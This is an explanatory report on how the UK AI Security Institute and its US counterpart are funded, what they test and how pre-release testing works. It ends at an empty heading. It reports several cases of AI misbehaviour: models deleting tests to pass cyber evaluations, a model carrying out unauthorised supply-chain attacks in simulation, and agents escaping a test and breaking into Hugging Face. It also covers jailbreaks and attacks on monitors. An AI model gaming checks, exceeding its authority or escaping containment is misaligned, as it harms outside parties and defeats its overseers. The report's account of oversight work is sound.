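# How the UK AI Security Institute spends public money on AI risk, compared with US funding for AI measurement

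## What are the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them, study what harm these models could do, and pay outside researchers to work on remedies. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is a smaller unit in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The unit has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since the autumn of 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body is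 a regulator or can stop a company from releasing a model.

Britain and the United States each fund both research on severe AI risks and measurement and standards that serve industry. It is partly right to associate Britain with the first and the United States with the second, but the balance in each country depends on how the two bodies have spent their money.

### From a taskforce to an institute

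British ministers set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and described it as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. That November, the government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and presented its plan for the next step to Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

The case for a public body was roughly that a state needs its own testers to find out what a new AI model can do. Developers test their own models, but they follow no common standard, and nobody outside the company can check the results. Few independent testers exist, and some tests bear on national security and need sensitive knowledge that only a government holds. Ministers gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

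They also gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out and encourage basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first evaluations were to cover four areas. Testers would assess how much a model could help malicious actors, for instance in cybercrime, biology or chemistry. They would study harm to society, such as bias, manipulation or damage to trust in institutions. They would test how well a model's protections hold up against people determined to break them. They would also look for abilities that might lead to loss of control, in which an AI system acts harmfully and people cannot stop or correct it. These include deceiving human operators and making copies of itself without help.

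The institute would not regulate, take responsibility for release decisions, or certify any model as "safe". Ministers conceded that evaluations might not find the full extent of what a model can do, and they hoped only for an early warning system. AISI therefore relies on developers choosing to show it their unreleased models, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, as voluntary.

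The AI Security Institute compares itself to a startup inside government. It had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, advises the Prime Minister on AI and used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Hiring from AI companies brings expertise and probably access, but it also means that a former OpenAI team leader helps run the body that tests OpenAI's models.

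### An American unit with three names

The Biden administration announced its own institute at the British summit, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary reference page. The administration placed it inside NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute also convened a national security testing taskforce of experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

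In 2024 the British and American institutes looked very similar. They agreed that April to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. By the end of the year they had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The first change of name came on 3 June 2025. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new CAISI as "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* that he did not disown safety altogether, and FedScoop judged the body's main role to be "more or less the same". NIST (2025) announced that the centre would stay within the agency. Later events support FedScoop's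 judgement, at least on testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on models that the public had not seen.

The second change followed a White House order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". The stated reason is that the old term no longer captures what the technology can do. The Hindustan Times, which printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gave another reason, which is that Americans have come to view AI less favourably and the President regards this as a branding problem. Under the order, "SI" covers the technologies that federal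 law already defines as AI, so the centre's new name does not refer to superintelligence as researchers use the word, for a system far more capable than any human.

NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. NIST last edited it on 30 September, the day after the order. The name CAISSI was in use by 12 October, when CNA published a report about the centre. It is fairly safe to infer from the dates and the wording that the order caused the centre's change of name.

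The centre's leadership has also changed repeatedly. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The report on CNA described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to the President's science and cyber advisers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November, cites two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics or industry could now influence the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the President might bring it prominence and money.

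By then the centre had also stopped publishing its reports on particular models, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. It has continued other work, and on 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for public comment on a draft about testing how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Legislative text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, and this basis in statute would make the centre harder to change by press release.

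| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce begins work | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; AI Safety Institute founded | US AI Safety Institute announced |
| April 2024 | Partnership with the US institute | Partnership with the British institute |
| August 2024 | | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| November–December 2024 | Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
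| February 2025 | New name: AI Security Institute | |
| 3 June 2025 | | New name: CAISI |
| 29 September 2026 | | Order on "Super Intelligence" |
| By 12 October 2026 | | New name: CAISSI |

### What the two bodies test, and the words for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Models do not keep this status for long. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier.

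An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In one AISI evaluation, researchers tested seven language models in two purpose-built simulated networks and measured how well each model could carry out a long sequence of attack steps.

That test measures capability, which is what a model can do when someone sets it the task. Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it relies on) without authorisation, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding is about propensity, but it also depends on capability, since a weak model may look well behaved only because it is not competent enough to misbehave.

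Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Safeguards interfere with capability tests because a refusal hides what the model can do, so developers frequently give CAISI, the US centre, versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to its May 2026 announcement.

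Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as intended, including when they are hard to supervise. If a programmer tells a model to repair some software until it passes its tests, and the model deletes the tests, it has not done what the programmer meant. Safeguards against misuse would not help, because nobody has misused the model. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found similar cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

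Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large, severe harm. A standard example is an AI system that helps a small group make and spread a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control over AI is a more disputed example. In 2023 the UK government attributed that worry to "some experts", and Michelle Donelan, the minister who wrote the foreword to the founding paper, acknowledged that the existence of some AI risks was contentious.

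Measurement science, finally, is research on how to measure reliably. Most tests limit how much computing an AI agent may use, and AISI has shown that raising the limit changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast the field appears to be moving. Two laboratories with different limits can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. A score cannot support a safety warning or a product comparison until somebody works out what it means and under which conditions it holds.

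American policy stresses the second of those uses. Since 2024, NIST has run a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which had about 280 members at its height. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". Even so, one of the consortium's six task groups deals with chemical and biological security.

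### Where the mandates part and where they overlap

The clearest difference between the two bodies is the risks their governments told them to focus on. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's national security tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control, one of the four British priorities from the start, is not on that list. The centre also has duties with no parallel in the British founding paper. It is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and work with NIST staff towards American dominance of international standards. British ministers also had commercial hopes, arguing that safer AI would spread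 faster through the economy, but they did not ask their institute to lobby other governments.

The two institutes' daily work is more alike than their mandates. In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI systems, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. When models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it anyway. DualChem is a measurement tool, with expert-reviewed questions kept private so that models cannot learn them in advance. It is also research on a severe risk, and Scale's head of policy said that the government had picked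 the subject.

Some of AISI's work resembles that of a standards agency. It has released Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, and a tool that saves computing by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. It belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on best practice for evaluations. It has also done work that has little to do with catastrophic risk, including a pilot study with another government unit of how much AI speeds up ordinary office tasks.

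The two bodies have continued to work together since dropping the word "safety" from their names. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

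## How much public money does the UK institute get, and where does it go?

AISI's planned budget for the financial year that began in April 2026 is £60 million. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million but did not say how many years the money would cover. Ministers publish how much they allocate to AISI but disclose much less about how AISI spends it. Some of the resources AISI most depends on, such as access to unreleased models, do not appear in its budget.

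### From start-up money to an annual budget

The government announced £100 million for the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. This was start-up funding for a new organisation, so comparing it with AISI's later annual budgets does not show that ministers cut the money. The Taskforce was tiny at first, with 14 researchers according to a government parliamentary answer on the website Parallel Parliament.

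The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the AI Security Institute (AISI) until the summer of 2026. In April 2025, DSIT allocated AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, out of a total research budget of £13.9 billion (DSIT, 2025). In June 2026, AISI still gave £66 million as its funding "per financial year", but the figure was out of date by then.

The newer figure is £240 million, which the Treasury gave AISI in the Spending Review of June 2025, when it set departments' budgets for several years ahead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and using AI in Britain. That October, DSIT (2025) split the £240 million into £60 million for each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

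The plan was therefore to cut AISI's budget by 9% and then keep it flat. DSIT said the money was "to maintain current operations". If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in the last year would buy only as much as about £56.5 million in the first. DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than prices over the same period. The government had no published plan for AISI to grow a year before the Treasury allocated another £120 million.

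Britain funds measurement as well as AI risk research. According to the same table of allocations, DSIT planned to spend £558 million over the four years on the National Measurement System, which supports the laboratories that keep measurements accurate for science and industry. That is more than twice AISI's share, though the system covers all kinds of measurement, not only AI.

DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match its final spending. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department, and a minister told the House of Lords that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* describes the worry this caused. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. The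 minister promised that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, would keep its £9.22 billion. Computer Weekly reported no similar promise about AISI's £60 million.

### The extra £120 million

On 24 October the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI, and four days later the Chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement with incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused trouble during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

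HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period the £120 million covers, although it gives one for some smaller sums, such as the £23 million that the AI Economics Institute is to receive "over the next three years". Post-Budget summaries by the trade magazine Professional Security (2026) and the industry body techUK do not give the period either. The £120 million equals two years of AISI's planned funding, but nobody can calculate the institute's new annual budget until the government states the period. If AISI received the whole sum in one year, its budget for that year would triple. If it received equal parts over three years, its annual budget would rise by two thirds.

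The money seems to be new. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) describes the Budget as providing "new money on AI security and cyber" but repackaging old money for quantum computing. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked the government to give AISI more money. These companies may have reason to support the body that tests their products, because AISI cannot block a release and its testers may find faults that a company would rather hear about in private.

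HM Treasury said the money would pay for testing, research and "developing technical standards". Standards are the traditional work of NIST in the US, so some of the new British money will probably pay for similar work.

### What AISI spends it on

Neither DSIT's plans nor AISI's description of itself divides the institute's budget into pay, computing, contracts and grants. In its accounts, DSIT (2026) broke down £15.5 billion of spending for 2025–26 by main area, with separate lines for items such as the weather service and rural broadband but none for AISI. The tables therefore do not show whether AISI spent its £66 million. Some information is still available on each kind of cost.

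AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams whose size it does not give. In February 2024 a minister mentioned "roughly 200 officials" in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but that figure also included the department's AI policy directorate, which worked on regulation and strategy.

If 100 technical staff each cost £200,000 a year, including pension and overheads, the total would be £20 million, or a third of the £60 million budget. The £200,000 is an assumption and the true cost may be quite different, but it would have to exceed £300,000 for technical staff to take up more than half the budget.

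Computing is the cost most likely to grow. An AI agent works through a long task in many steps, each of which uses paid computing, and testers have to repeat tasks because an agent may fail at the first attempt and succeed at the fourth. Cheap tests may mislead, because tight limits on computing can hide what a model is able to do. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) quotes AISI's warning, in a July 2026 briefing, that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI had tested more than 30 models by that month, according to DSIT. With a fixed budget, it has to choose between testing many models briefly and testing a few thoroughly. A flat £60 million would have made this choice harder every year, which is perhaps the best practical argument for the increase.

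AISI puts its grants to outside researchers at more than £15 million, again without saying over what period. Individual awards can be small. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million scheme with a limit of £200,000 per project. AISI and DSIT give no figure for contracts with outside companies.

On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs who scrutinise government, complained to Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, about the difficulty of meeting with AISI. The committee had asked for a meeting in July to complete an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI took almost two months to confirm the request, then offered a date when Parliament would be away for the party conferences. The government was moving AISI between departments during those weeks, which may partly explain the difficulty. But MPs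 should be able to question AISI easily, because so little is published about its spending.

### What the budget leaves out

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which belongs to a national programme that also serves university researchers. The programme includes the AI Research Resource, a pool of supercomputers for AI research. Its Isambard-AI machine opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and the government has committed £1 billion to make the pool 20 times larger. The government has separately promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. DSIT's allocations for 2025/26 put the money for the AI Research Resource in the budget of UK Research and Innovation, so AISI's own budget of £66 million understated what its work cost the public. The size of the gap depends on how much of the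 computing AISI uses, a figure it does not give.

Public supercomputers also help with only some of AISI's work. Its researchers can use them to run open-weight models and train small models for experiments. But the most capable closed models normally stay on their developers' servers, so AISI still needs the developers' consent to test them.

This arrangement can easily break down. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had examined them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said his government had since worked with the White House to keep AISI's access. On 12 October he announced that AISI was again testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government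 Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. British funding pays for AISI's testers but does not secure their access to new American models, which the companies and the US government control.

Companies sometimes contribute in kind as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits (free use of their models) to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, not to AISI. These credits are not equivalent to cash, because the lab can spend them only on those two companies' products and they probably cost the companies less than their face value to supply.

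### The rest of the 2026 security package

AISI's £120 million was one of several security items in the Budget.

| Item | New money | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m, plus up to £200m in model credits | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Biological surveillance; medical countermeasures |
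| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Cyber defence with AI agents |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigating and responding to "rogue agentic incidents" |
| AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence, Manchester | No separate sum given | Training government cyber and AI experts |

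techUK puts the security total at more than £415 million. That is the sum of the table's first five rows and leaves out the £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security reported from the Budget. With or without the unit, AISI receives a little over a quarter of the money. It used to be the obvious home for government work on severe AI risk, and it now has several neighbours.

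The cyber items complement AISI's work. AISI measures how well AI models can attack computer networks, while the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre are meant to use AI to defend them. Both come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the NERV Centre will be part of the NCSC, which first announced the Cyber Shield in May 2026. AISI's results should help these bodies judge what kind of attack to prepare for.

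It is less clear how the AI Biosecurity Lab will fit in. Its main task is to use AI against biological threats, whatever their origin, while AISI's work in biology studies whether a model could help someone cause harm. Those tasks hardly overlap, but Eastern Eye reported that the lab would also identify risks that could arise from increasingly powerful AI systems, which is close to what AISI already does. It also reported that the government had yet to give details of the lab's remit. The lab relies on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may make it harder for it to judge impartially whether those companies' models are dangerous, and this is a good reason to leave that question with AISI.

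The National Agentic Security Unit has the remit closest to AISI's. An AI agent is a system that can take actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, and the unit is to deal with agents that do so without authority. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already asked Narayan about one such case in its letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable objected to the word "rogue" for these events, telling TechRadar that it was "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", presumably from the companies that had failed to contain their agents.

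In his speech on 12 October, Narayan gave the task of working out how to contain such incidents to AISI, the NCSC and the culture department, which now handles cyber policy. About two weeks later, the Budget gave £40 million to a separate unit. Professional Security's report does not specify where the unit will sit or how it will share the work with those three bodies.

AISI could sensibly use controlled tests to study why agents misbehave, while the unit investigates what they have done in the real world, so that each has evidence the other needs. The government also plans to amend a cyber security bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, which could give investigators information that AISI cannot get from voluntary agreements. Staffing is the more likely problem, because few people can work out why an AI agent did what it did, and the new unit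 will probably try to hire the same ones as AISI.

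## What does testing before release involve, and has it changed the models?

Before a company releases a new model, it may give AISI temporary access to a nearly finished version. AISI's staff test the model, tell the company what they found and later publish some of the results. AISI reports that companies have fixed weaknesses in their safeguards because of this work. There is much less evidence that a test has changed a model itself or delayed its release. Companies can also decline to take part, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

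### How AISI gets access to a model

Access to a model begins with an agreement with its developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere have memoranda of understanding with the British government, all of which include a commitment to work with the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Such memoranda normally record what each side intends and are not legally binding. Google DeepMind's memorandum of December 2025 covers research, including shared data, joint papers and studies of questions such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning. Microsoft's agreement of May 2026 is closer to testing, since AISI describes it as covering high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

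AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, but the first results it published, that May, came from models that anyone could already use, according to its *Fourth progress report*. In June, Anthropic gave AISI a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AISI shared its results with the US institute. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that this access was probably as shallow as possible.

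Stein-Perlman worried that refusals might have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic had techniques for getting answers without refusals but described them as internal, so he inferred that AISI did not have them. AISI might then find nothing dangerous in a model, even though users with much more time would later get dangerous help from it. He contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. He was relying on what Anthropic had not mentioned, which is fairly weak evidence. But the worry is sound, and companies have since given AISI more access.

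### The joint tests of 2024

The best public account of how a test works is a technical report by the American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI (2024). It describes how they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024, before Anthropic released the model on 22 October.

Staff first ran early versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted their instructions and the test environments, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed the results before writing them up. The practice round was meant to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, because a badly worded instruction could make a model look safer than it is.

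In many of the tasks, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote some reasoning and proposed an action, such as a command to run. The software carried out the action inside an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. Where a real user could easily check whether an attempt had worked, the testers gave the model several attempts and counted the task as solved if any succeeded.

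NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the institutes' separate tests of biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with three others, including its predecessor. On the US institute's 40 public cyber challenges, the new model solved 32.5% and the best of the other models solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. On the UK institute's "apprentice" level cyber tasks, the new model led by 36% to 29%. With 40 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of such a score is about seven percentage points, so neither result gives much reason to rank one model above the other.

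The institutes also gave reasons why their scores might be too low. They had limited time with the model, while users would have longer to learn how to get the most from it. They also spent far less on computing than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. They warned readers not to treat the report as a fair comparison between products, because they had tuned their agents to work well with Anthropic's models.

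Anthropic received the initial findings before the release, but the public had to wait until 19 November, four weeks after the release. AISI did not publish its biology findings. NIST's summary gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a detailed account of what a model can do in biology would also help people who want to misuse it. Outsiders also cannot repeat the whole cyber test, because AISI wrote 32 of its 47 challenges privately.

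Both institutes found that people could routinely get around the safeguards they tested, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The release was less reckless than that suggests, because the American testers had found the model well below human experts on most of their biology questions, other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses, and a developer can have further protections outside the model. The institutes had also stated that their report was not a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release, and they left the decision to Anthropic.

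The joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed the same pattern. OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. The *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, mentions that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" but does not include their results. Anthropic had likewise given its joint test a single sentence, without the findings, in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The institutes also warned that an updated version of a model might behave differently, so their results might not apply to the version released.

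### What had changed by 2026

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, which largely removes Stein-Perlman's worry about cyber testing.

AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team did the work. Other teams examine chemistry and biology, safeguards, and whether a model misbehaves unprompted, so different specialists can test one model at the same time. The cyber team used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for a model to find.

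GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours, so AISI must have run several at once to fit them into four days. Henry de Zoete, AISI's head, wrote that his staff had expected the test to remain useful for much longer. If every new model passes a test, AISI can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous.

AISI also disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers intended, although the models still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as an unintended "position of assumed compromise". The test therefore showed what the models could do once they had a foothold in a network, but gave much less evidence of whether they could get one. AISI plans to test both starting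 points in the next version. More time with the models might have let staff correct the error and rerun the test before the launch.

| Model | What AISI received before release | When the public saw results |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | A pre-release version for a "limited period" | Four weeks after release |
| o1, December 2024 | "A version of the o1 model" | 13 days after release |
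| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Nothing | No pre-release results |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | A pre-release version for four days, without cyber safeguards | About two weeks after release |

AISI notes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect what the models do with their safeguards on. OpenAI also said that the public version has stricter protections and that customers who want wider access must pass further security checks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report. The danger the public model poses therefore depends on how well those protections hold, which a test with the safeguards off cannot measure.

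Ministers now receive some results before the public does. TRT Haber reported that the Prime Minister had the Zero Energy findings before he spoke to MPs about AI on 30 November, the day before AISI published them. Briefing ministers early is close to the institute's original mission of minimising surprise.

The public sees much less. The titles and summaries on AISI's blog name only about a dozen of the more than 30 models it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results from two years of tests, mostly in combined form. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes one finding, that protection against misuse varies substantially between developers. Combining the results protects companies' secrets and probably makes companies more willing to share them. But combined results don't show which developers had weak protections,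 which a hospital or bank choosing a model would want to know.

### What companies have changed

Most of the documented effects of testing concern safeguards. In safeguard tests, a form of red-teaming, specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. They try to make it give help that it should refuse. Their most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a general method that gets around a model's rules on many kinds of request. AISI reports such weaknesses to the developer, which can then strengthen its filters, its monitoring or the model's training.

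Developers have given AISI more access to their systems for this work. In September 2025, AISI wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it tools and safeguard details that they do not make public (AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*). The US centre took part in the same work. AISI said the aim was to find weaknesses and help companies fix them, but it named no specific fix in that post. Three months later, Beaumont wrote that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, and that AISI's work had led to "concrete mitigations".

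AISI is making these claims about its own success, and outsiders cannot check how many of the weaknesses companies have fixed. Still, the claims probably have some substance. Both companies have publicly described their work with AISI, and a company has good reason to fix a weakness that a government has just shown it.

The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI can take some credit for this, but probably not most of it. Developers have their own red teams and reasons to avoid a scandal, and nobody knows how much they would have improved their safeguards without AISI.

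According to the same release, testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Safeguards that take several hours to get past will probably deter a casual user, but a well-organised group with expert knowledge could put in the time.

Changes to the models themselves are harder to find, perhaps partly because of timing. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the end of AISI's tests. A company can add a filter or tighten its monitoring in a few days, but retraining a model and checking the result is likely to take longer. The company would then have to wait until the next model to act on findings about this one's abilities or behaviour. AISI could have more influence if it saw models earlier in their development, and some of its work has moved in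 that direction. In July 2026 it described attacks on the monitoring systems that companies use to watch AI agents inside their own organisations.

A test can also support a company's own judgement of risk. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", its highest level of concern, and AISI later said that its results supported this rating. Outside confirmation is useful because a company might be tempted to understate its product's danger, though here OpenAI had already chosen the highest rating. It is not publicly known whether AISI's private findings influenced that choice.

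Beaumont's list of AISI's ten achievements in 2025 does not mention a developer delaying or cancelling a release. If AISI had caused that, it would have been an obvious achievement to include, unless the developer had insisted on secrecy.

### The objection that companies can refuse

Critics point out that a developer can keep a model from AISI, or let AISI test it and then ignore the findings. AISI has not claimed otherwise, and wrote in a post about its first year that companies were "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models".

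The clearest refusal came from Anthropic. It launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 after letting American bodies test it, but did not give the model to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete told the chair of the Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had not let any organisation outside the United States use the model. This suggests that Anthropic was not trying to avoid AISI in particular. But Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

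Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. ITPro, citing Politico, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to review the models before foreign partners saw them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. If the reports were right, the public could use these models before the British government had tested them.

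The White House dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers the King hosted in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. An early warning system that depends on this kind of diplomacy is not very secure. Asked whether the new access would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

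AISI's defenders can reply that cooperation has grown despite these setbacks. More companies have signed agreements, and AISI's access has deepened, from a near-final Claude in June 2024 to safeguard details in 2025 and a model without its cyber safeguards in 2026. In the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Companies may also be franker with AISI because it cannot punish them, whereas an engineer might ask a lawyer before showing a regulator where a filter fails.

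These replies are good ones for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but much weaker for one that suspects its model is dangerous, has a rival about to launch and would lose a lot of money by waiting. That company has the most reason to refuse a test or dismiss the result, and it is also the one a government most needs to examine. It would therefore be unwise to rely on voluntary testing to stop a reckless company, though it can make careful companies more careful.

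### Where British law stands

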